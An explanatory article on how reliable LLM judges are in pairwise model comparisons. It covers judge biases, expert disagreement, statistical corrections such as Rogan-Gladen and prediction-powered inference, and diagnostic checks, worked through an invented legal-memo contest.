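The elaborate methods sometimes matched the simple one and sometimes did much worse. On harmful requests, they raised GPT-4.1's error from 10% to more than 40%. Without expert scores, someone might reasonably have chosen the longer rubric or the optimised prompt and never discovered the mistake.

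The optimised prompt also shows what can go wrong when models provide the standard. The software tuned it on artificial examples that one model wrote and another scored, and an expert only scanned the labels for errors. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompt fitted those examples too closely. But it did well with some other models, so the method does not always fail.

These errors do not always lead to wrong verdicts in a pairwise comparison. A grader that scores every answer half a point too low has a large error but still picks the right winner. The models were also older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the best method may differ for newer judges.

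### How reliable human judges are

Human verdicts are a standard only if people can judge the work, and sometimes they barely agree. In the study behind TASTE, four researchers scored each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair. The table groups the results by the first researcher's confidence.

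| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all levels of confidence, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion did not help overall, only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence afterwards, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Agreement rose further, from 68% to 83%, when the researchers kept only pairs with a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, although the 83% comes from 19 comparisons.

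The 77% for the final test therefore applies to a selected set of clear cases. It is also an approximation, because many of the pairs combine proposals that no second researcher had scored together. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that a second researcher had scored together.

Some of the disagreements came from mistakes. In the recorded discussions, 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal and 9% because one did not know of relevant earlier work. Others were differences of opinion that more care would not remove. About 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would perform or how future AI would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. If experts disagree because their opinions differ in these ways, a model judge that sides with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

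People also respond to appearance, as the public's votes in Chatbot Arena showed, and GDPval's experts noticed layout too. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well at document formatting and slides, while GPT-5 was more accurate and lost mainly because of formatting errors. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files, fix the layout and avoid wordiness raised its win rate with human graders by 5 percentage points. Much of that gain was probably deserved, since more than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares before.

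An assertive tone may sway people too, as it swayed the model judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested. The risk is presumably greatest when readers cannot check the claims themselves.

A human check can be worse than none if the graders lack expertise. In the RAND study, the non-experts' scores were further from the experts' than GPT-4.1's were, on both essays and biology. After adjustment for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage was 3 percentage points on essays and 1.5 on biology, though the biology difference could be chance. The comparison is rough because each test had only three non-experts. The model also cost less than a thousandth as much as they did. An organiser who can afford only non-experts may learn little by adding them.

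Hiding the models' names does not guarantee a blind comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names from the file names but left the files' contents unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so an expert with a favourite model could have recognised its work.

### Where a human check changes the conclusion most

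A human check is least likely to change the winner when the tasks have verifiable answers and one model is clearly more accurate. In that case, the organiser can save the experts' time by using the answer key, or even a fairly weak model as the judge.

Expert readers matter most when good and bad work can look alike. A research plan can be well written and still have little chance of succeeding. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models write research proposals using only literature available by 2025, then had experts compare some of them with papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A judge that relied on presentation would underestimate how much better the human work was. In professional work, a tidy spreadsheet can likewise rest on a bad assumption, and a persuasive legal memo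 can rely on an overturned case.

When a model judges its own work or a related model's, an expert can also catch favouritism that doesn't show up in the win rate. The lower agreement on OpenAI models' output in GDPval and the models' preference for their own work at Epoch suggest that this is a practical concern.

These concerns all apply to the legal memos in the invented case. At GDPval's pace, one lawyer would need more than 50 hours to compare all 50 pairs, and three lawyers would need more than 150 hours in total. If each lawyer were right 82% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority of three would be right about 91% of the time. Shared mistakes would lower that figure. If even one lawyer compared a random sample of the pairs, the company could check whether experts prefer A anywhere near as often as the judge does, and could use the lawyer's verdicts to correct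 the win rate.

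## Correcting a win rate with a small set of human labels

If people also judge some of the pairs the model judge compared, an organiser can estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and correct the win rate. These pairs form the calibration set. The correction works best when the judge is accurate and the two models are fairly evenly matched, so a result like 47 wins out of 50 is among the hardest to correct.

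### Working back from the reported win rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be A's true win rate, meaning the share of pairs in which humans prefer A. Let q1 be the chance that the judge picks A when humans prefer A, and q0 the chance that it picks B when humans prefer B. The judge's votes for A include correct ones and mistaken ones, so

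reported win rate = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + 1 − q0. Solving for θ then gives

θ = (reported win rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the invented case, the reported win rate is 94%. Suppose that when A's memo is better, the judge picks it 98% of the time (q1 = 0.98). A's true win rate then depends on how often the judge picks B's memo when B's is better.

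| q0: how often the judge picks B when humans prefer B | A's true win rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 95% |

In the top row, humans prefer A in 25 of the 50 pairs and B in the other 25. The judge picks A, on average, in 24.5 of the pairs where humans prefer A and 22.5 of the pairs where they prefer B, for a total of 47, or 94%. A judge this one-sided would have to strongly favor something in A's answers, such as their formatting. But the company cannot rule out such a judge from the 94% alone, and A's true win rate rises by 36 percentage points as q0 goes from 10% to 30%.

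### Why a lopsided result is hard to correct

The company has to estimate q0 and q1 from human labels, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected win rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here p is the reported win rate and n is the number of pairs that only the judge has labeled. The calibration set has m0 pairs in which humans preferred B and m1 in which they preferred A.

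Suppose a lawyer reads all 50 pairs of memos, with these results:

| | Judge picked A | Judge picked B |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer preferred A | 42 | 1 |
| Lawyer preferred B | 5 | 2 |

The company then has A and B write another 1,000 pairs, and the judge again picks A in 94% of them. The estimates are q1 = 42/43, or 98%, and q0 = 2/7, or 29%, so the corrected win rate is 86%. Its standard error is about 12 percentage points. More than half of the variance comes from the estimate of q0, which is based on only seven pairs. Dividing by q0 + q1 − 1, which is only 0.26, also multiplies every error by almost four.

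The company could have ignored the judge and counted the lawyer's choices. A won 43 of 50, which is also 86%, with a standard error of only 5 points and a Wilson interval of 74% to 93%. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the corrected win rate, which includes an adjustment for small samples, runs from 72% to 100%. So the judge's 1,000 extra verdicts, used this way, leave the company less certain than the lawyer's 50 labels alone.

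More labels would help, but the company would need many of them. If the lawyer prefers B in 14% of pairs, the company needs about 360 labels to collect 50 such pairs.

Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the mix of labels deliberately. The organiser first labels a small pilot set, such as ten pairs of each kind, to get rough values of q0 and q1. The rest of the labels should then follow the ratio

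m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

For a judge with q0 = 0.7, q1 = 0.9 and a reported win rate of 50%, the ratio is 1.73, so humans should prefer B in about 127 of 200 labelled pairs. In simulations, this rule gave shorter intervals than an even split.

The rule assumes that q0 and q1 are both close to 1, but the invented judge has a q0 of 0.30. For this judge, the rule would take 27% of the labels from pairs in which humans prefer B, whereas minimising the variance formula directly gives 35%. Either share is hard to reach because only about 14% of pairs are of that kind, and nobody knows which ones until someone has read them.

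### How the correction did on Chatbot Arena votes

Lee and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena for six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. They treated the votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the pairs for calibration and corrected the win rates on the other 90%.

The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

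Removing the bias did not always improve the ranking. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never put the six models in the right order, but the corrected ones did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the raw order was right in 86% of trials and the corrected order in only 46%. GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so correcting it with a small calibration set mostly added noise. When 40% of the pairs were used for calibration, the corrected order was right in 75% of trials and the raw order in 61%.

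They also asked when the correction is more precise than a plain count of the same human labels. Suppose the judge is equally accurate in both directions, labels are plentiful and the judge's verdicts cost nothing. By their formula, the correction is then more precise only if the judge matches the human choice at least 85% of the time when the contestants are evenly matched, and at least 95% of the time when the true win rate is 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction improves precision depends on the task as well as the judge.

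Disagreement among people can make 85% agreement impossible for a judge to reach. Even a perfect judge would match a single GDPval expert only about 82% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, does not estimate q0 and q1 separately. It takes the judge's win rate on the unlabelled pairs and adds the average amount by which humans and the judge differ on the labelled ones:

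corrected win rate = judge's win rate + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict)

A verdict for A counts as 1 and a verdict for B as 0. The lawyer and the judge disagreed on six of the 50 pairs. In five the judge picked A and the lawyer B, and in one the judge picked B and the lawyer A. The lawyer's verdict minus the judge's therefore averages (1 − 5)/50, or −8 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 94 − 8 = 86%. Its standard error is just under 5 points, compared with 12 for the first method, because PPI does not divide by a small number.

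A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

corrected win rate = human win rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on unlabelled pairs − judge's win rate on labelled pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The software sets λ to minimize the variance of the estimate, so a poor judge gets little weight. In large samples, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

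In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals. They tested two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and calibrated on 10% of the votes, which was 41 to 49 per rival. The 90% intervals from the Rogan-Gladen formula were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to show which model won. Those from PPI were 35 to 44 points wide, and those from PPI++ were 27 to 30. Intervals around the raw win rate were narrow but unreliable. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival, they never contained the true value.

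PPI++ was the best of the corrections, but even with it the judges may have contributed nothing. In an even contest, the textbook 90% interval from 41 to 49 human votes alone is only 23 to 26 percentage points wide.

### Why high agreement does not make a correction unnecessary

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people on a sample, then analyse its raw scores as if they were human scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this can produce badly wrong results, and introduces evalstats, a free software package that applies PPI to common statistical tests.

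Arawjo simulated studies with no real difference between the conditions, so a sound test should give a false positive only 5% of the time. On five-point ratings, raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a level usually described as almost perfect. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. On yes/no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but in one case with an agreement of 0.81, about 37% of tests still gave false positives. False positives probably persist at high agreement because a judge with little random error has less noise to hide a small, consistent bias. Averaging many gradings can inflate an effect size in the same way.

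A demonstration with real data used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had given the essays on each topic nearly identical average scores, from 3.06 to 3.15 out of 5. Arawjo had six models from different providers score the essays and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averaged scores agreed with the raters' scores at a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which is conventionally called "substantial agreement".

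In a standard test on the panel's scores, luck would produce differences this large only about once in 5,000 studies, and three of the six pairs of topics appeared to differ significantly. In the same test on the raters' scores, luck would produce the differences about 47% of the time. The panel had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06, and with hundreds of essays those small biases were enough to produce a significant result. After correction with the 120 human labels, the difference disappeared. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of essays and found a difference in 5% of them.

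These were essays on different topics, not answers from different language models, but the same arithmetic applies when a judge slightly overrates one model. A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In an artificial example by Arawjo, a change to a system's instructions improved its writing by 1.5 points out of 25 but made its answers shorter. The judge favored long answers and scored the two versions as equal. Correcting the scores with 15 labels per version put the improved version ahead by 1.43 points. Other random sets of 15 labels did not always work as well, and the correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of draws.

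### How many human labels a judge can save

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, and evalstats gives no corrected result with fewer than 15. The benefit of adding a judge depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between human and judge verdicts. If people label N_lab out of N items, the corrected result is about as precise as

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab/N))

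human labels would be on their own. With 30 labels, 300 items and a ρ² of 0.4, N_eff is 47, so the judge is worth 17 extra labels. Arawjo suggests a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

The judge of the legal memos fails that test. It agreed with the lawyer on 44 of 50 pairs, or 88%, but ρ² is only about 0.15. Adding its verdicts on 1,000 more pairs would make the estimate only as precise as one from about 58 of the lawyer's labels alone. The agreement is high mostly because A wins so often. If experts preferred A in 94% of pairs, a program that always picked A would agree with them 94% of the time.

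The minimum of 30 labels is also less reliable when one model wins most comparisons. At a true win rate of 94%, 30 labels would include only about two pairs in which humans prefer B. If the judge disagrees with humans on 5% of pairs, there is about a one-in-five chance that 30 labels contain no disagreements, and PPI would then treat the judge as perfect. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary pairs to the labels, with one judge error in each direction. Arawjo leaves win rates to future versions of evalstats, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for pairwise comparisons.

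Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no better at judging than the contestant is at the task, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. With randomly sampled labels and yes/no scores, the best possible correction multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). If the judge's agreement with humans is at least 50% but no higher than the contestant's score, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the multiplier cannot exceed 2.

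In a pairwise comparison, the contestant's score is its true win rate. If A's true win rate is 94%, a judge can save more than half of the labels only if it agrees with humans on more than 94% of pairs. The theorem does not cover an even contest with a judge that is better than chance, because agreement is then higher than the 50% win rate. The 1/(1 − ρ²) formula still applies in that case, and a judge that is equally accurate in both directions would need to agree with humans about 85% of the time to halve the number of labels.

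In practice, the savings were usually smaller. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below 2 for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability helped somewhat.

The limit on label savings is higher for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many could save up to three quarters of the labels. Such a judge is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

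### When the corrections fail

PPI needs the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the pairs in the test. The Rogan-Gladen formula also works when the labelled pairs have a different true win rate, provided q0 and q1 are the same in both sets. Suppose a judge has a q0 of 0.7 and a q1 of 0.9, and A's true win rate in the test is 50%, so the judge reports 60%. If the labels come from tasks on which A deserves to win 75% of the time, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out on those tasks. PPI therefore leaves the test result at 60%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects it to 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer their method for this reason.

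But tasks that differ in A's win rate may also differ in how hard they are to judge. If the company calibrates on contracts and tests on tax memos, q0 and q1 may also change, which would make both methods fail.

A judge's error rates can also vary between the models being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the common shortcut of calibrating a judge once and reusing its error rates for other models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked individual answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts put it 12 to 13 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen formula with shared error rates put it 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. This correction increased the error because both judges were much less reliable on Gemma 3's answers than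 on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

A judge related to A creates the same danger. Favouritism raises q1 and lowers q0, so labels from the contest between A and B reflect it, but error rates from a contest between two unrelated models do not. Suppose A and B are equally good, but favouritism gives A 64% of the wins. The formula returns 68% if the company assumes that the judge is right 90% of the time in both directions, and 85% if it assumes 70%. To detect this problem, Fiedler recommends reporting q0 + q1 − 1 for each contestant, along with the difference between contestants and its confidence interval.

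*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of PPI also assume that earlier verdicts do not influence which pairs come next, and it proposes a version for tests in which they do. GDPval-AA is one such test, because it mostly pairs models with similar ratings.

Finally, both methods estimate which answers the labellers prefer, and the labellers can be wrong. If A's memos are better in 94% of pairs and each lawyer is right 82% of the time, with random mistakes, lawyers will prefer A in only about 78% of pairs, and a perfect correction will give 78%. Having several lawyers judge each pair would reduce this error. It would not remove a bias that the lawyers share with the judge, such as one toward tidy formatting, because the lawyers and the judge would agree and there would be no difference to correct.

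## Checks that separate a real difference from an artefact

The company that reported 47 wins out of 50 can test most of the other explanations by changing one part of the comparison and running it again. The quickest checks need only a few dozen more verdicts from the judge, while the slowest take days of lawyers' time.

### Comparing system A with itself

The company can enter A twice, under two names. A writes each of the 50 memos again, and the judge compares the two versions under the original rules, including the rule for which side comes first. Neither name should win much more than half. Yagubyan puts the threshold for statistical significance at 33 wins out of 50, using the usual 5% level. If one name did that well, the set-up would be favouring one side regardless of the text, perhaps because the order is fixed or a program cuts off the other side's files.

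A simpler version shows the judge the same memo twice, so only a tie is correct. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, using answers to 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public collection of better and worse answers. Their judges were two Qwen models, each with neutral and with strict instructions, and none of the four combinations picked a winner between identical answers. But when the answers differed, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better one only 59% of the time with strict instructions, compared with 82% under neutral ones. A judge can therefore pass this test and still be poor at telling good answers from bad.

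Identical texts can also hide position bias. In another of their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B returned a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts. But when two equally good answers differed in wording, it picked the same position in both orders on 58 of 60 pairs. Comparing the outputs of two separate runs of A is therefore a better test than comparing one memo with itself.

The company should run this check on the same day as the main comparison. Scale AI's *Smoothing out LLM variance* reports that results from an identical test with model judges moved by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next.

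Comparing model A with itself cannot detect a bias that favours both copies equally, such as a preference for A's style or developer, or a choice of tasks that suits A.

### Comparing A with a damaged copy

To test whether the judge notices quality at all, the company can add known faults to copies of A's memos, for example by deleting a filing deadline or citing an overturned case. If the judge prefers the intact memo only about half the time, it cannot detect that kind of fault, and its preference for A over B is not evidence of which system makes fewer such mistakes.

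Usami and colleagues built a graded test from ten tasks with five requirements each. When one answer met one requirement fewer than the other, three judges picked the fuller answer 61%, 94% and 100% of the time. When the gap was five requirements, all three always picked it. Stricter instructions stopped Qwen2.5-32B from choosing between equally good answers, which it had done in 26% of verdicts, but also reduced how often it picked the fuller answer at a one-requirement gap from 94% to 50%. Someone who measured only false preferences would have thought the stricter instructions were an improvement.

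Some judges approve nearly everything. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, found that 14 models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. Those models marked each item separately, and faults may be easier to see in a direct comparison.

The damaged copy also helps readers judge how large a difference a win rate reflects. If A's intact memos beat copies without the deadline 94% of the time, then A's 94% win rate against B may reflect a difference no larger than one missing point per memo.

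A stricter version compares A's damaged memos with B's intact ones. If A still wins about 90% of the time with the important legal content removed, that content cannot explain most of its lead. If A's win rate collapses, the judge's verdicts do depend on content, though style may still have added to A's original wins. The check covers only the kinds of fault that the evaluators introduced.

Some of these checks can be automated. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, released a tool that tests how judges respond to changes in an answer's formatting, wording and length.

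### Removing formatting and matching length

Next, the company can convert all the memos to plain text, trim each pair to a similar length and have the judge compare them again. Suppose A's win rate falls from 94% to 70%. Its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale has then dropped from 2.75 to 0.85, so about two thirds of the lead depended on formatting and length.

Someone should confirm that the trimming removed no legal points, because lost content could also explain the fall. Tone, vocabulary and familiar phrasing remain after the conversion, and a judge related to A may still favour them.

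### Changing the judge's family

If A's lead mostly disappears with a judge from an unrelated developer, the original verdicts depended on the judge. If the lead survives, the result is less informative than it might seem.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models from three developers judge 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers on which visitors had already voted. The answers came from nine systems, which form 36 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked 34 of these 36 pairs in the same order as the voters. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did so for 30, and GPT-6 Luna for only 21, slightly more than the 18 expected from a random ranking.

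The votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of systems. The table shows how often the judgments of three of the judges, alone or in agreement, also showed a significant winner, and how often it was the same winner.

| Source of the verdict | Pairs with a significant verdict | Same winner as the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
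| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring agreement filtered out most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 of the 23 pairs undecided. It did not help with Haiku and Flash-Lite, because both made the same single mistake. Without the votes, an organiser could not have known which of these situations applied.

A judge from a third developer may also be biased. Luna, an OpenAI model, showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. If A were built on an Anthropic model, a company that chose Luna as its independent judge would have picked another judge biased towards A.

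Changing the judge also cannot reveal a preference that all the judges share. Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the answer pairs where all three named a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Part of that excess may come from the voters, since each pair had only one vote and a careless vote would make every competent judge appear wrong. For the same reason, Haiku's closer agreement with the voters does not prove that it judges quality better than Opus.

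### Using an outsider's tasks

To test the tasks themselves, someone with no stake in either system writes 50 new ones before seeing any output from A or B. A writer who has already seen A do well on contracts may unintentionally include more contract tasks. The company should also stop adjusting A before seeing the new tasks. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, lists tuning a set-up on the data used for the final results among the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the final evaluation as a starting point.

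If A's win rate fell to 60% on the new tasks, the old ones probably suited A. But the rate could also have fallen because the outsider asked for a different mix of work, so the brief should specify the mix, ideally from a record of what the client's lawyers did last year. The check does not remove any bias in the judge.

### Asking people to judge a random sample

Having lawyers read some of the pairs takes the most time, perhaps an hour or more per pair. They should read a random sample of all 50 pairs, with the systems' names removed.

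Suppose one lawyer reads 30 pairs and prefers each model 15 times. The Wilson interval runs from 33% to 67%, which is incompatible with a 94% win rate by that lawyer's standards. A 24 to 6 split is harder to interpret. Its interval, 63% to 90%, also excludes 94%, but if a model deserved to win 94% of the time, the lawyer's ordinary mistakes could lower its win rate to about 78%, which is well inside the interval.

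The lawyer may share the judge's bias towards neat formatting. Giving the lawyer the plain-text versions would remove the formatting, but a confident tone or recognisable style could still influence the lawyer's choice.

### Crossing authors with judges

A crossed design, in which every judge compares answers to every author's tasks, shows how the effects of author and judge combine, which changing them one at a time does not. Suppose B helps write another 50 tasks, both systems answer all 100, and two judges, one related to each system, compare every pair of answers. The invented figures below are A's win rates.

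| | Judge related to A | Judge related to B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks written with A's help | 94% | 80% |
| Tasks written with B's help | 78% | 50% |

Log-odds are better than percentage points for comparing the judge's effect on A's and B's tasks, because a win rate has little room to rise as it nears 100%. In percentage points, the choice of judge misleadingly appears to matter twice as much on B's tasks (28 points) as on A's (14 points). With two contestants, log-odds equal the Bradley-Terry lead.

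| | Judge related to A | Judge related to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks written with A's help | 2.75 | 1.39 | 2.07 |
| Tasks written with B's help | 1.27 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Average | 2.01 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

The author effect is the difference between the row averages, 2.07 − 0.63 = 1.44. The judge effect is the difference between the column averages, 2.01 − 0.69 = 1.32. The two effects are almost exactly additive here, since changing the judge moves the result by 1.37 on A's tasks and 1.27 on B's.

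If each side's author and judge favour their own system equally strongly, the biases cancel in the overall average log-odds of 1.35, and A's real advantage is a win rate of about 79%. Using A's author adds half of 1.44 to the log-odds, which raises the win rate to 89%. Also using A's judge adds half of 1.32, which raises it to 94%.

The four figures don't show whether the biases are equal. The correct win rate would be the 50% in the bottom right corner if only A's author and judge were biased, and 94% if only B's were. Adding an outside author and an unrelated judge as a third row and column would help show which side had moved the result.

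The effect of a taste that both judges share also stays in the 79%, because it adds the same amount to all four cells. Suppose both like A's headings enough to add 1 to its lead. The real lead is then 0.35, a win rate of 59%. If both authors avoid tax questions and A is bad at tax, A's lead is also too large in all four cells. Repeating the grid in plain text would remove the effect of the headings, and tasks based on the client's records would restore the tax questions.

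With 50 tasks per author, the 95% interval around 79% runs from about 72% to 85% if the 200 verdicts are independent. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because both judges read the same memos. Larger grids need a regression with a term for each author, judge and task. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents a statistical framework of this general kind for assessing judges' reliability while answering the main research question.

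### Which distortions are large enough

Before running every check, the company can ask which distortions could plausibly have produced its result. Moving a win rate from 50% to 94% takes a shift of 2.75 in log-odds. This table uses bias estimates from the studies of judges to show how far each bias would move the win rate between two equally good systems.

| Distortion | A's win rate | Share of the distance to 94% |
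|---|---|---|
| Family preference, average of four open models | 57% | 10% |
| Self-preference, average of eight recent models on medical questions | 67% | 26% |
| Longer answers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge | 70% | 31% |
| Markdown in every answer, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 72% |
| Markdown in every answer, with GPT-4o | 55% | 7% |
| Always coming first, with Gemma 2 | 88% | 72% |

Family preference of this size cannot by itself turn an even contest into a 94% win rate. A formatting cue in every one of A's answers could account for most of the gap, and the two Gemini effects together would account for all of it if they add up on the log-odds scale, which nobody has tested. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same formatting would account for almost none of the gap.

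Position could have contributed only if the company did not randomise the order of the responses. Task authorship is missing from the table because the studies that isolated it measured accuracy or ranks rather than win rates. Its effect could still be large, since a task author can make every task depend on a feature that only one system has.

The estimates come from different judges and tasks, so they are only a guide to what the company should check first. The company could test how much formatting affects its own judge by giving it fifty of A's answers, each in a formatted and a plain version.

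### What official and laboratory guidance recommends

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting the results as preliminary and voluntary. A companion guide, AI 800-3, covers statistics. According to NIST's *New Report*, common analyses of benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance or misstate the uncertainty. The agency recommends explicit statistical models, which can separate sources of variation such as the difficulty of individual questions. It tried this approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks.

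NAAIMES, whose members include the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, built its July 2026 guidance on the NIST draft but gives more specific advice about judges. Evaluators should check a model judge against human judgements on a representative sample and look for bias in its verdicts. They may also use several judges, measure how well those judges agree, or apply prediction-powered inference. They should report results with standard errors or intervals and keep logs from the judge as well as from the models being compared. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy for a judge, so an evaluator who follows it and finds that the judge is poor must still decide whether to use it.

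In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. The institute also warns that a model judge can make systematic mistakes that skew a result in one direction. It wants evaluators to disclose the judge's version and prompt, how extensively people audited the verdicts, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

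Google's October 2026 guidance advises teams to test whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time, measure the judge's agreement with human experts after correcting for chance, and use more than one judge (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

The correction for chance makes a large difference in a lopsided contest. The formula for Cohen's kappa is

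kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented calibration set, the lawyer and the judge agreed on 44 of 50 pairs, or 88%. The lawyer chose A in 86% of pairs and the judge in 94%, so they would have agreed on 0.86 × 0.94 + 0.14 × 0.06, or about 82%, even if their choices had been unrelated. Kappa is therefore only about 0.34. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and likewise argue that raw agreement overstates how well judges tell answers apart.

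Google's other two measures are weaker evidence, because judges can be stable and agree with each other while sharing a bias. Google suggests that consensus between models can help teams spot problems without immediate human review, but comparing Haiku with Flash-Lite would not have revealed the mistake they shared.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples for the human check. That is enough to expose a very poor judge, but too few to show how the judge treats B in a contest as lopsided as A's.

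El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols but gives little guidance on what those evaluations should involve.

### What a report has to disclose

A reader can run these checks, or judge whether the company did, only if the report includes:

- the tasks, who wrote them, and whether the author had already seen either system's work
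- both systems' complete answers, with model versions, settings and system prompts
- the judge's exact version and instructions, and the rules for order and ties
- every verdict, including repeats and both orders, rather than the win rate alone
- how many versions of the system or the test the company tried before this one
- how the company chose any pairs that people judged, who judged them and what they decided
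- any commercial or technical link between the contestants, the task author and the judge

The answers are the most useful item because an outsider who has them and the tasks can damage copies of the answers, strip their formatting, use another judge or hire a lawyer to assess them, without access to A or B. Only trying new tasks and running A a second time require that access.

Some material has to stay private, such as clients' documents or tasks the company plans to reuse. The Canadian institute suggests sharing sensitive details with trusted outside bodies under suitable controls. For the legal memos, the company could give an independent reviewer all 50 pairs and publish the reviewer's verdicts with a few anonymised examples.
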